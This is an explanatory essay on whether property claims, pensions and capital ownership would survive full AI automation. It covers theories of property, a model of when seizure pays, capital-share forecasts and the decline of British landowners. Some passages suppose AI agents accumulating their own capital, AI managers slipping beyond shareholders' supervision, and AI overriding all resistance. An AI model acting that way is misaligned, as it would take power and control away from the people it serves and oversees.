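# Property rights and capital ownership once AI has replaced human labor

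## What makes a property claim hold, and what AI would change

Property rights are recognized rights to use an asset, take the income from it and keep other people out. Most working-age households today live mainly on wages and use property as a home, extra income or savings for old age. Artificial intelligence (AI) could change that. Under full automation, when machines can do every job at least as well and as cheaply as people, few people could earn a living by working, and most would have to live on what they owned or what others gave them.

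*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites earlier research in which automation widens wealth inequality because owners of capital receive a larger share of the gains. Under full automation, the capital share (the part of total income that goes to owners of assets rather than to workers) could approach 100 percent. But owners receive this income only while others respect their claims. A claim here means a recognized right to income from an asset or to a say over it. Most claims depend on an enforcer, which is whoever can in practice make others respect them: courts, police, armies and registries, together with the people or machines that staff them. Owners' claims would be least secure under decisive AI, meaning AI that lets its holder, human or AI, override everyone else's resistance. That holder could easily ignore other people's shares, pensions and land titles.

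### What an owner is entitled to

The economist John Umbeck based his definition of a property right on exclusion. In *The California Gold Rush* (1977), he wrote that a person must be able to keep out all rival claimants before deciding how to use the property and who gets the income. The power to sell also depends on exclusion, since someone who cannot exclude others has nothing to sell. Umbeck added that because a right concerns the future, it is an expectation that the owner's decision about the asset will take effect.

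The common forms of property combine these powers in different ways. A share entitles its holder to a dividend when the directors declare one, to part of whatever remains if the company closes and pays its debts, and usually to a vote in electing the directors. It gives no right to enter the company's premises. A funded pension is a claim on a pool of investments built up from contributions. The member receives money in retirement, while trustees or fund managers choose the investments and normally cast the votes that come with them. A pay-as-you-go pension has no such pool. Today's workers pay today's retirees, so the scheme loses its source of funding when wages disappear. A land title comes closest to full ownership. Its holder can occupy the land, build on it within the planning rules, rent it out, sell it and keep others out.

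One person can have the right to an asset's income while another has control rights, the power to decide how the asset is used. A landowner has both. A small shareholder has a right to income but very little control, and a pension member has a right to income but almost no control. In ordinary times few people mind, because law and competition push managers to pay out what they owe. Full automation makes this separation more important, because whoever controls the machines may also control the means of enforcing everyone else's right to income.

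### Four ways to lose

An owner can lose an asset or its income through expropriation, which is taking by force or by law without full compensation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Boyce and Bruner, 2009) describes how William the Conqueror declared all the land in England his own after 1066 and, when he needed money, took back estates he had granted and resold them to higher bidders.

A tax leaves the owner with the title and takes part of the asset's income or value, normally under a general rule. The line between taxation and expropriation is not sharp, because a tax that takes all of an asset's income affects the owner the same way expropriation does. In practice, the difference is often whether the people who pay have some say over the rate. King John took a seventh of the value of his barons' holdings to pay war debts. In 1215 the barons responded with Magna Carta, which barred new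 taxes without the consent of a council of nobles.

Dilution shrinks an owner's share of total wealth without taking any of the owner's assets. Suppose a family's holdings grow by 2 percent a year while total wealth, most of it in machines the family does not own, grows by 20 percent. After twenty years, the family is about 50 percent richer, but total wealth has grown 38-fold, so the family's share has fallen by 96 percent. The family can buy more manufactured goods than ever, but it will be outbid for things in fixed supply, such as well-located land, and whatever influence comes with relative wealth will go to others.

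Owners can also lose control while the income continues. A company may exchange voting shares for non-voting ones, or a government may install its own managers and keep paying dividends. This loss provokes the least resistance because the payments still arrive, but owners then depend on the goodwill of whoever controls the company.

### Respect from force and respect from habit

One explanation for why people respect each other's property is that claims depend on the ability to fight for them. The best-known statement of this view is Umbeck's *Might makes rights* (1981). According to Benson's *An Economic Theory of the Evolution of Governance* (1999), Umbeck's central prediction is that people accept a division of property only if it gives each of them at least as much as they could expect to get by violence. Force then determines who starts with what, even when everyone agrees to the division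 and no one fights.

Umbeck tested the idea on the California gold rush, where for a time there was hardly any state to confound the test. James Marshall found gold on January 24, 1848. On February 12 the military governor, Colonel Mason, abolished the Mexican mining laws and did not replace them. Miners were legally trespassers on federal land until 1866, but the government did not evict them.

In 1848, at most 10,000 miners worked California's gold region, which covered some 10,000 square miles. Umbeck found no agreement from that year that gave one person an exclusive piece of ground. Small groups shared the gold they washed out, and a miner who disliked his group moved upstream. Nearly everyone carried a gun, yet observers reported little violence. California's population reached about 107,000 by the end of 1849 and perhaps 264,000 by the end of 1852. As ground grew scarce, miners called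 meetings and divided it into claims. Umbeck collected nearly 200 of the resulting agreements, and in every one the miners had settled the terms by majority vote. He explained this by assuming that miners were about equally able to shoot each other, so the majority could have won by force what it won by voting.

Two episodes in his material fit the force account well. John Sutter, who owned the mill where Marshall found the gold, at first demanded up to half of what miners dug nearby, relying on a treaty with the local Indians. The demand dropped to a third, then lapsed in the summer of 1848 when a party from Oregon refused to pay. On one river bar, the early arrivals had staked out large claims. Newcomers who far outnumbered them called a meeting and voted to cut all claims to forty feet, and the early arrivals had to submit. The 1856 code of the Kelsey district also fits this account. It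 allowed claims of 150 by 60 feet on ground that others had already worked, but only 100 by 50 feet in newly discovered ravines, as one would expect if miners were equalizing the value of claims rather than their area.

Umbeck also offered evidence that the claims were property in practice. Miners spent heavily on ditches and sluices that paid nothing for months or years, and they bought and sold the richer claims for thousands of dollars. When federal law offered full title in 1866, hardly anyone applied, and gold output did not noticeably change.

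Karen Clay and Gavin Wright dispute how secure these claims were. Their *Gold Rush Legacy* (2012) drew on 52 codes from 1850 to 1852. All 52 limited the size of a claim and 42 required the holder to work it, but only 24 had rules for settling disputes. Jumping a claim that seemed abandoned was the most common way to acquire one, and the codes protected jumpers as well as holders. An earlier article on the same codes, *Order Without Law*, described the outcome as chronic insecurity and litigation. Boyce and Bruner add that as the number of miners grew, each had more reason to leave the defense of other people's claims to someone else.

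The dispute matters here because miners had to work their claims to keep them. At Jackass Gulch, a miner forfeited a claim by staying away for five days without a good reason once there was enough water to work it. The best-known example of property without a state was a system for people who worked their own ground, among rivals of roughly equal strength. It offered little to absentee owners, and nearly all human owners would be absentees under full automation.

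The other answer is that people respect possession because each expects the others to. David Hume set out this convention account in 1740, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. He reasoned that it is in my interest to leave you your goods provided that you do the same for me, and that the habit grows stronger as people learn the disadvantages of breaking it. No ruler has to design the convention. Hume compared it to two people rowing a boat. Course notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* present the comparison as a table of payoffs, in which both people do best when both row and a person who rows alone does worst. Once both are rowing, neither gains by stopping.

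The economist Robert Sugden gave Hume's idea a modern form in *Spontaneous Order* (1989), which opens with a fishing village in Yorkshire where, by an unwritten rule, the first person onto a stretch of shore after high tide had the right to the driftwood there. Sugden adapts a model of animal conflict by the biologist John Maynard Smith, which Krier (2008) explains with numbers in *The Evolution of Property Rights*. Two animals meet at a territory worth 2, and an injury counts as −4. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning the territory or being injured, so each averages (2 − 4)/2 = −1. If both are peaceful, they share the territory and get 1 each. If only one fights, it gets the full 2.

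Now suppose every animal fights when it holds the territory and gives way when it does not. Each is the holder half the time, so each averages 1 and nobody gets hurt. An animal that always fights in this population does worse, because it gets 2 as holder and −1 as intruder, an average of 0.5. This rule of fighting only as holder can therefore spread and persist without police. In Sugden's version, people copy successful behavior rather than inheriting it as animals do. Possession serves as the signal because everybody can see who holds a thing and nobody can fake holding it.

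The rule is stable only while the harm from injury exceeds the value of the territory, and this limit is the part of the model that bears most directly on AI. If that harm falls from 4 to 1, two fighters average 0.5 each. An animal that always fights then averages 1.25 against animals that defend only what they hold, more than the 1 it would get by deferring to holders, so respect for possession breaks down. Krier similarly concludes that rising values can threaten property as well as create it.

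Krier also objects that accounts like Umbeck's assume what they need to explain, which is how miners who could not yet trust each other met, voted and kept to the result. The economist David Friedman's *A Positive Account of Property Rights* (1994) addresses that puzzle with Schelling points, outcomes that people settle on because they stand out from the alternatives. An agreed boundary stands out, and someone who concedes a little past it has no obvious place to stop, so a threat to fight over even a small violation is believable. Friedman also argued that expectations about what others will do control even the armed men who enforce the law.

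*Real Property, Spontaneous Order, and Norms in the Gold Mines*, by the legal historian Andrea McDowell, compares Sugden's theory with eyewitness reports from the gold fields. Order there rested on a reasonable prediction that other claim holders would defend their rights, and the parties to a dispute accepted the arbitrators' decisions without enforcement. This supports Sugden's theory, but it also shows how much the convention depended on people who could fight back.

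Both accounts work best when the parties are nearly equal in strength. Where one side is far stronger, Benson expects it to demand a large share of everything and, in the extreme, to own the weaker people too. Benson describes a range of tributes and taxes between equality and slavery. The stronger party limits its demands to the extent that its subjects could still build a force of their own and would think it worthwhile if it demanded too much.

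### When seizure pays

A simple condition brings these restraints together. It is this report's own illustration and not a result from the literature. Seizing an asset worth S to the stronger party pays only if

S > c + r + dG/(1 − d) + m

Here c is the cost of carrying out the seizure, and r is the expected cost of resistance and punishment. G is what the stronger party gains each year from the owners' continued cooperation. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit received next year. If the seizure ends cooperation, the stronger party loses G every year starting next year, and the value of those losses today is dG + d²G + … = dG/(1 − d). The value that the stronger party places on honoring claims for any other reason is m.

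Take an asset worth 100 and a discount factor of 0.9. The table shows what happens when automation lowers the restraints together and separately.

| Situation | c | r | G | dG/(1 − d) | m | Total restraint | Claim worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 20 | 30 | 10 | 90 | 5 | 145 | holds |
| After automation | 2 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 21 | fails |
| Only enforcement becomes cheap | 2 | 5 | 10 | 90 | 5 | 102 | holds, barely |
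| Only cooperation loses its value | 20 | 30 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 64 | fails |

With these numbers, the owners' cooperation is the largest restraint on the ruler, and losing it is enough to make the claim fail even if seizure stays as costly as before. Other numbers could rank the restraints differently. The result also depends on how patient the ruler is. Even before automation, a ruler with a discount factor of 0.8 would value the owners' future cooperation at only 40, the restraints would total 95, and the claim would fail.

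G falls when labor loses its value because most people cooperate by working. They run the businesses, staff the offices and pay tax on what they earn, and they do less of this if they expect to lose the proceeds. In Boyce and Bruner's model, this restrains a despotic king, who cannot take the surplus and still leave his subjects a reason to produce it. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) describes advanced AI as capital that grows without wages, collective bargaining or dependence on people. A ruler with such capital can seize a factory and keep it running. G need not fall to zero, since owners might still have savings to lend or assets that the stronger party cannot easily copy, but these give them less bargaining power than a workforce that can stop working.

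The same term explains why rulers who could seize property often tax it instead. Suppose that, before automation, a levy brings in 30, costs 5 to collect, meets resistance worth 10, reduces cooperation by 1 a year (9 in total) and sacrifices 1 of m. The restraints total 25, so the levy is worthwhile for the ruler, although outright seizure is not. Once cooperation is worth little, a ruler loses the main reason to keep the rate moderate.

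Automated enforcement would affect both c and r. Human enforcers have interests of their own. In 1848 a soldier in California earned $7 a month, while a miner averaged about $20 a day. Troops deserted in large numbers, rewards for their capture failed, and Mason admitted that he lacked the force to compel obedience. The federal government had similar trouble earlier with lead mines in the Midwest, where, by Clay and Wright's account, its royalty system broke down in the 1830s when federal agents helped smelters evade payment and sold off mineral land fraudulently. Machines that follow orders would not desert or take bribes, so c would fall. It would fall further where the record of ownership is a database entry that the enforcer can change. Resistance would also be less effective, because crowds and strikes work partly by persuading soldiers and officials to hold back.

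Cheap enforcement can also protect owners, if they are the ones who have it. Petach's *Property Rights and Violence* used United States census records of deaths from 1850 to 1880, before barbed wire was widely used, and found that violent deaths rose where fencing cost more. Ranchers and farmers who could fence cheaply had less to fight over. Automated guards and courts could protect shareholders and landowners in the same way, which would raise c and r for anyone who tried to take their assets. The numbers in the table assume that the stronger party commands the machines.

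Some claims would survive even then. If an asset is worth only 15 to the stronger party, restraints of 21 are enough for the claim to hold again. The restraints have to exceed the asset's value to the taker, not its value to the owner, so a pension that its owner depends on entirely may be safe because it is trivial to a party with vast output of its own. This protection weakens when one operation can take many claims together. Ten claims of 15 in the same registry are worth 150. If the operation still costs 2 and still meets resistance worth 5, while the lost cooperation and m grow tenfold to 90 and 50, the restraints total 147, which is less than the taker would gain.

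For the single claim worth 100 to hold after automation, m would have to rise from 5 to at least 84. The increase could come from laws that the stronger party regards as binding, from values that developers have trained into an AI, or from several powerful owners who rely on the same registries and do not want anyone to set a precedent for seizure. The condition does not cover dilution, in which the owners' share of the world shrinks even though no one seizes anything and every claim can hold.

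## The forecast that owners of capital will receive nearly all income

In *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition* (December 2024), the blogger L Rudolf L argued that ownership could become far more unequal even if every property claim holds. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Rudolf pointed out that factories are easy to buy but talent is not, because able people are rare, hard for outsiders to recognize and often committed to their own projects. Anyone with enough computing power could copy an AI worker, so money could buy skilled work directly. People with ability but no money would lose their usual way to advance, and states would lose a reason to educate their citizens and keep them prosperous. Rudolf thought a basic income could prevent poverty, but worried that society would become static, with a person's standing depending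 on what their family owned when AI replaced human labor.

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, explains the financial step in this argument. If everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, everyone earns about the same return, and the distribution of wealth stays roughly the same.

A year after Rudolf, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, predicting that the gaps would keep widening. They started from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. They think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about an automated future.

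### Capital as a replacement for labor

The difference between past and future depends on how easily capital can replace labor. Let Y be total output, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labor. Economists often relate them by the function

Y = [aK^p + (1 − a)L^p]^(1/p)

Here a is the weight of capital, between 0 and 1, and p, which is at most 1, measures how easily capital replaces labor. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models developing economies with a similar function, converts p into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.5 the elasticity is 2, so when wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, firms use about 20 percent more equipment per worker.

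In a competitive market, a unit of capital earns what one more unit would add to output. Multiplying this by K and dividing by Y gives

capital share = aK^p / [aK^p + (1 − a)L^p]

The ratio of capital income to labor income is therefore [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^p. As capital per worker grows, this ratio rises without limit if p is above 0, and the capital share tends to 1. If p is below 0, the ratio shrinks and the capital share tends to 0. As p approaches 0, the capital share approaches a. The table uses a = 1/3 and units of capital that make K/L start at 1.

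| | K/L = 1 | K/L = 100 | K/L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share, p = 0.5 | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| Capital share, p near 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Capital share, p = −0.5 | 33% | 5% | 0.5% |

Workers' share of income can fall even as their wages rise. In the first row, the wage is 4 times its starting level when K/L reaches 100 and 34 times when K/L reaches 10,000, although by then labor's share has fallen to 2 percent. Trammell and Patel therefore count an economy as fully automated once it no longer needs labor, even if some people still work for high wages. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, found that a falling labor share is a robust result of full automation, but that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how much natural resources limit production.

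For most of modern history, the substitution parameter p seems to have been below 0. A third hammer adds little when a worker has two hands, so accumulating capital lowered its return and raised wages. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found very robustly that capital does not easily replace labor in the United States. They also note that among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Jones and Tonetti model the same limit task by task. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, even infinite output of every other task cannot raise total output above that of the scarcest task.

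In developed countries, however, the capital share moved between 20 and 40 percent instead of falling toward zero as it does in the table's last row. The usual explanation is that most inventions save labor, which has the same effect in the formula as adding workers, so effective labor grew about as fast as capital. But *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that labor's share in the United States fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, and estimates that further automation would lower it again while raising average wages.

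Machines that can do every task would end the shortage of workers. Additional robots would then stay useful without more people to run them, so p would be above 0 and the first row of the table would apply.

### A house and an index fund

Who benefits depends on who owns the capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for income in the United States before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About 25 percent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If everyone held their wealth as shares in one fund that owned all the world's capital, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75 as capital's share of income approached 1. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

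Actual fortunes differ in kind as well as in size. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, mostly in the homes they live in. Stocks are far more concentrated:

| American households by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock held by households, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

In 2022, 42 percent of Americans held no stock at all.

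A cheap house would gain little from automation, because it provides no more shelter when robots improve. Land is usually a small part of its price. The median American house costs $411,000, enough to buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The rest of the price is for the building, which wears out, and for nearness to other people, which Trammell and Patel expect to matter less. The very rich might bid up the finest beaches, but they would have no use for a million ordinary houses around Kansas City. An index fund holds a small piece of every listed company, including those that own the machines, so its dividends would grow with their output. The fund's price might still fall, but that would matter less to someone living on the dividends.

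Even index funds leave out unlisted companies. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19 percent by the time Trammell and Patel wrote. They attribute the rise mainly to intangible assets such as unpublished technology. Small investors cannot judge what such assets are worth, and a firm that explained them to the public would help its competitors. Large investors can examine the firm privately and will pay more. Listing also becomes less attractive as wealth concentrates, because the public has less money to invest.

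This exclusion is incomplete, since listed companies own stakes in private ones and banks lend them small depositors' money. AI might also make private technology easier to value. But pension members still face the risk that their fund will pay everything it owes and miss the fastest growth. Founders of new firms have often overtaken old fortunes, but Trammell and Patel expect that to stop once machines with owners replace human entrepreneurs.

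### Savers, spenders and a tax on capital

If everyone then saved the same share of income, earned the same return and faced the same taxes, inequality would settle at some high level. But small differences in behavior would keep it growing. Suppose two people each own $1 million, earn 30 percent a year and pay no tax. One saves 90 percent of her income, so her wealth grows by 27 percent a year. The other saves half of his, so his wealth grows by 15 percent. After 20 years she owns $119 million, about 7.3 times his $16.4 million. He consumes five times as much as she does in the first year, but after about sixteen years she consumes more than he does.

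Unequal returns also widen the gap between owners. If two owners start with equal wealth and both save 90 percent of their income, but one earns 30 percent in private firms and the other 20 percent in public ones, the first will be about 4.3 times richer after 20 years. An heir who spent a fortune could never earn it back by working. Poor countries would face a similar problem, because their main way of catching up has been to combine imported equipment with cheap labor.

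Trammell and Patel propose a high and progressive tax on capital. The example of the two owners shows why the rate would have to rise with wealth. A tax of 44 percent on the saver's return, with none on the spender's, would hold both fortunes to 15 percent growth. If both paid 44 percent, the saver would still be 3.3 times richer after 20 years. Trammell and Patel would also tax large inheritances heavily and subsidize small ones. They argue that people care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend, so taxing inheritances discourages less saving. They would rather distribute capital than income, because capital carries control over production. Taxing land and other natural resources would not drive them abroad, but they earn only about 5 percent of world income.

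However, capital can leave, and full automation would make leaving easier. Owners can move capital abroad by reinvesting their profits there. Suppose someone has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one raises its tax, and all new investment then goes to the other. At a 5 percent return, the low-tax country has twice as much of the capital as the high-tax one after about eight years. At 30 percent, this takes about a year and a half. Robot factories also would not need a skilled local workforce, and some might operate in international waters or in space.

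Governments could close these exits by cooperating, and larger countries have forced smaller ones to comply before. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America if they hid American customers, and Switzerland gave up its bank secrecy. The threat worked because tax havens have small economies. With full automation, the haven that attracts the most capital could outgrow the countries trying to punish it, and might threaten them militarily. Trammell and Patel call the hope of a lasting global agreement tenuous.

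### Whether accumulation would stop

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts both the forecast and the tax. He argues that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100 percent, which would require either that machines replace people perfectly in everything or that capital grow without limit relative to labor. Savers will keep adding capital only while its return covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting. Albrecht puts that compensation at 3 to 5 percent a year. Depreciation could be 30 percent a year for advanced AI hardware, because rapid progress makes last year's machines obsolete. For capital to keep growing without limit, its return would have to stay above roughly 33 percent forever.

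The production function above can quantify this objection. With a = 1/3 and p = 0.5, one more unit of capital adds 1/9 + 2/(9√(K/L)) to output. This return starts at 33 percent and falls toward 11 percent as capital accumulates. If savers need a return of 8 percent to cover depreciation and compensate them for waiting, accumulation never stops and the capital share tends to 1. If they need 13 percent, accumulation stops when capital per worker is about 138 times its starting level, with a capital share of 85 percent. If they need 33 percent, it never starts, so easy substitution alone does not ensure that the capital share approaches 1.

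But better technology would raise the 11 percent floor. If a group of robots could build its own replacement in two years, the return before depreciation would be about 50 percent, well above Albrecht's threshold. Whether the forecast holds depends partly on how fast machines can reproduce themselves, which cannot be determined from today's data on capital and labor. Albrecht also mentions land as a possible source of diminishing returns. A shortage of land would limit what machine owners earn, but the gains would go to landowners and not necessarily to workers.

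Albrecht's case against the tax is strongest during the transition. If savers insist on a fixed return after tax, a capital tax makes them save less until they get that return again. The economy then has less capital, so wages fall. A global agreement would stop capital from moving but could not make anyone save. The fall in wages is a serious harm while most people live on wages. The objection weakens as wages become less important, because people who receive the tax revenue can gain more from it than they lose in pay. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would slow growth but think it is still worthwhile.

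While people still have jobs, their savings help pay for automation. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models the point at which machines and other capital generate enough saving to finance further automation on their own. Until this "breakaway", when investors stop needing workers' money, automation can reduce its own funding by cutting the wages from which workers save. In the model, investors may start relying less on that money while it is still useful, because they expect it to run out. Pension savers would then lose bargaining power before the last jobs disappear.

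### What people could still sell

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, doubts that jobs would disappear at all. In 1810, 81 percent of Americans worked in agriculture. Two centuries later 1 percent did, and the rest had found other work, much of it work that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. In *AI and the Human Condition*, Thompson predicts that people will still want art, conversation, entertainment and sex from other people, however good the machines become. The economist Alex Imas makes a related argument in *What will be scarce?* He expects spending to move toward a "relational sector" in which human involvement is part of what the buyer pays for.

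Trammell examined this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) and found that a mild preference for human work could be enough. Suppose a person's satisfaction from machine-made goods K and human-made goods L is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machines can provide ten times as much satisfaction as people can, but the supply of machine-made goods keeps growing while people's labor is limited. The capital share eventually falls because people have nearly all the machine-made goods they want. With L fixed at 1 and prices proportional to the satisfaction from one more unit, machine-made goods take 91 percent of spending when K is 1, 48 percent when K is 5 and about 1 percent when K is 10.

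Trammell still expects labor's share of income to fall toward zero, mainly because people rarely run out of new things to want. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today as competitors kept inventing other drinks, even though none is exactly like Coke. Intelligent machines could invent new products in the same way across the whole economy. Human performances also take time to enjoy, and better machine-made entertainment would compete for that time. Spending on weapons, cybersecurity and legal services could also grow without limit, because their value depends on having more than a rival.

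This reply is persuasive about the direction but leaves open how large the remaining human sector would be. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6 percent. The sector would have to grow enormously to support a population without other work, and a few stars might receive most of the pay. Still, Thompson's examples suggest that some people could earn a living under full automation without depending on property.

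Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that labor's share of income goes to zero even if people keep doing some of the work. In the model, nobody pays a worker more than it would cost to have computers do the same job. Wages stay positive, but output keeps growing with computing power, so labor's share shrinks. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and 10^54 for all the computers that might eventually exist. At that rate, eight billion brains would provide less than one part in 10^26 of the eventual total. Today's computers together perform about 10^21 operations per second, far fewer than humanity's brains, so the result describes a distant limit. Near-term changes may be much smaller. In the modest scenario of Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, AI adds less than half a percentage point to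 GDP growth by 2030.

### Who owns, and who enforces

None of these calculations shows that people will own the machines or that anyone will respect their shares. Zvi Mowshowitz made this the main criticism in *Dos Capital*. The forecast assumes that humans remain the main owners of capital, that they can still manage it sensibly, and that others respect their property indefinitely and on any scale. If AI systems could own property, the best investors among them would presumably outgrow human owners, just as the saver outgrew the spender. Thompson also finds it odd to imagine that AI this capable would still be under human control and subject to today's property law.

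Alexander's reply to Rudolf lists eight ways in which a permanent class of owners might fail to form. In one, AI kills everyone. In another, the rich divide their fortunes among many children, though Alexander doubts this would matter much, because some would keep theirs whole. He thinks it quite likely that governments will intervene. Voters who tolerate billionaires today might not tolerate immortal ones who employ nobody, and could tax them enough that old fortunes grow more slowly than the economy. This would work only if the government controlled powerful AI, or if so many rival groups had it that none could overthrow the government. In his later Astral Codex Ten essay *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he describes capture by a few oligarchs as a narrow range of outcomes between annihilation and plenty for all.

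Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a ruling elite with a robotic army could suppress a revolt without needing popular support, but they suggest that ordinary people might keep some leverage through the power to destroy. They expect redistribution to become easier as long as democracy lasts, because nobody will need the incentive of high pay to work hard.

If the forecast is right, large fortunes will also become more tempting to seize. The saver's $1 million would grow to $119 million in twenty years, and a stronger party that would not have bothered to take the original sum might decide to take the larger one. Unless the law allowed private armies of machines, the owner would depend on the government for protection. That government would have to be strong enough to collect the proposed tax from the richest people in the world, but still take no more than the agreed rate.

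## British landowners in the Industrial Revolution

In the 1810s, the economist David Ricardo made an earlier version of the forecast that owners will receive nearly everything. He expected landlords to take a growing share of national income because the population would keep growing while the supply of land stayed fixed. Piketty, in a passage reproduced in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of Capital* (2018), writes that rents stayed high for a long time, but that the forecast failed because farmland eventually lost value relative to other wealth as agriculture's share of the economy shrank.

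Britain's landowners held most of the country's capital and dominated Parliament, so they were well placed to own the new industrial economy too. No one seized their estates, but they still declined. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that their decline should worry anyone who expects humanity to live as shareholders in an economy run by AI.

### Why the old capital might not be enough

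Millidge assumes a peaceful transition in which people own all the capital at the start, and gives five reasons why they would still lose their position. One is that capital changes form. Before industrialization, capital was mainly farmland, which paid a modest, predictable return. Factories and railways were riskier but could grow much faster, so industrialists who started with little overtook families who had owned land for centuries. The most valuable assets in an AI economy may likewise be things that few people own today.

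Spreading money across the whole economy would solve this problem if it were possible, but most of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new firms. Early industrialists often started with a small loan, bought one factory or mine and expanded by reinvesting the profits, so there were no shares for a cautious landowner to buy.

Newcomers also capture value because they know more than the owners do. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could set a farmer's rent to take most of the surplus. When a mill owner wanted the same field, the landlord had little idea what the mill would earn. Landlords also competed with each other, so the mill owner paid the market rent and kept the rest. Millidge expects independent AI agents to build up their own capital in the same way, by keeping earnings that human investors don't know how to charge for.

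The fourth reason is dilution, which accelerates when the economy grows quickly. The fifth is that investors own companies but managers run them. Shareholders already struggle to supervise a company from outside, and they would struggle more if its managers were AI systems that worked faster than people in industries no human understood. People could therefore lose practical control of capital while still owning most of it. Millidge thinks they would probably live better than they do now, even as their share of the economy shrank toward zero.

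### How fast dilution works

Millidge argues that even a 1 percent leak compounds. If old owners lose 1 percent of their share of total wealth in every round of growth, they keep 0.99^100, or 37 percent, after 100 rounds. But a leak of 1 percent of new value does much less damage than this. Suppose total wealth grows at a rate g each round. Newcomers take a fraction q of the growth on the old owners' assets and keep all the growth on their own. After n rounds, the old owners' share is

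share = [(1 + (1 − q)g)/(1 + g)]^n

Old owners' share falls by a fraction qg/(1 + g) each round. This fraction approaches q only when growth is extremely fast, so Millidge's 37 percent is the limiting case. The table gives the share they keep after 100 rounds.

| Newcomers' part of the growth on old assets | 2% growth per round | 5% growth per round | Doubling every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 95% | 61% |
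| 10% | 82% | 62% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 37% | 9% | almost nothing |

Millidge thinks that incumbents today probably capture less than half of new value, so the bottom row is the most relevant. Its first entry also resembles 19th-century Britain, whose economy grew by roughly 2 percent a year. Over 100 years at that rate, total wealth grows 7.2-fold and the old owners' wealth 2.7-fold, so their share falls to 38 percent. At 30 percent a year, the same fall takes only eight years, because the loss depends mainly on how many times over the economy grows. Landowning families had three generations to notice that farming's share of the economy was shrinking, but owners in a fast AI transition might have less than a decade.

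The formula leaves out money that flows from newcomers back to old owners. Landowners charged rent for building land, took royalties on coal and sold strips of land to railway companies. If newcomers take half the growth on old assets but old owners take a tenth of the growth on the newcomers' assets, the old owners' share settles at one-sixth instead of falling toward zero. Millidge is right that old owners would have to capture all the new value to keep the whole economy, but they could keep a substantial part of it with less. Differences in saving, like those between the saver and the spender in the forecast, could raise or lower their share.

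The same arithmetic shows how much index fund investors could lose by missing the early growth of private companies. Suppose total wealth grows by 30 percent a year, and founders and private backers take a fifth of the growth that fund investors would otherwise receive. After 20 years the fund investors are 74 times richer, but total wealth has grown 190-fold, so their share of it has fallen by 61 percent. An index fund is still much safer than a farm or a single company, but it protects its investors' standard of living better than their share of total wealth.

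British landowners also faced a legal obstacle to spreading their wealth. Many estates were under family settlements, which made the current holder a "tenant for life" who received the income but could not freely sell the land. This kept heirs from gambling away the estate, but also from moving wealth out of land and into railways. Rothery's *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935* describes how the Settled Land Acts of 1882 and 1890 gave tenants for life the power to sell and reinvest, although the proceeds still belonged to the settlement. Farm incomes were already falling when the first of these acts passed.

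### Losses in the market

Around 1700, Britain's farmland was worth four to five years of national income and made up most of national wealth. Farmland is now a negligible part of the total, and housing, offices, machines and patents have taken its place. Total wealth did not shrink in the 19th century. Most estimates put it at six or seven years of national income both before and after industrialization, although some recent ones put the 1910 figure closer to five. Growth in other people's wealth diluted the landowners' share.

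Rubinstein found in *Men of Property* that the largest group among the Victorian rich had made their money in commerce and finance, especially in the City of London, rather than in factories. Rubinstein also compiled a directory of everyone who left at least £100,000 in personal assets between 1809 and 1914. According to the London Review of Books' *Golden Dolly*, its first volume lists 881 people who died between 1809 and 1839, about one death in ten thousand, including nine millionaires. Such lists understate the landed rich because they rely on probate valuations (the official values of estates at death), which left out land until the 1890s, so a duke with vast estates and little cash might not appear at all.

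From the 1870s, landowners faced falling prices as well as dilution. Railways and steamships brought in American wheat, and refrigeration later made meat imports possible. Many landowners' farm incomes fell steeply in the fifteen or twenty years after 1878, some by as much as half, and farmland had lost almost two-thirds of its value by the early 20th century. Parliament could have softened this market loss by restoring the Corn Laws, the taxes on imported grain that it had repealed in 1846, but it did not. Germany, whose landowners faced the same competition, restored grain tariffs in 1879.

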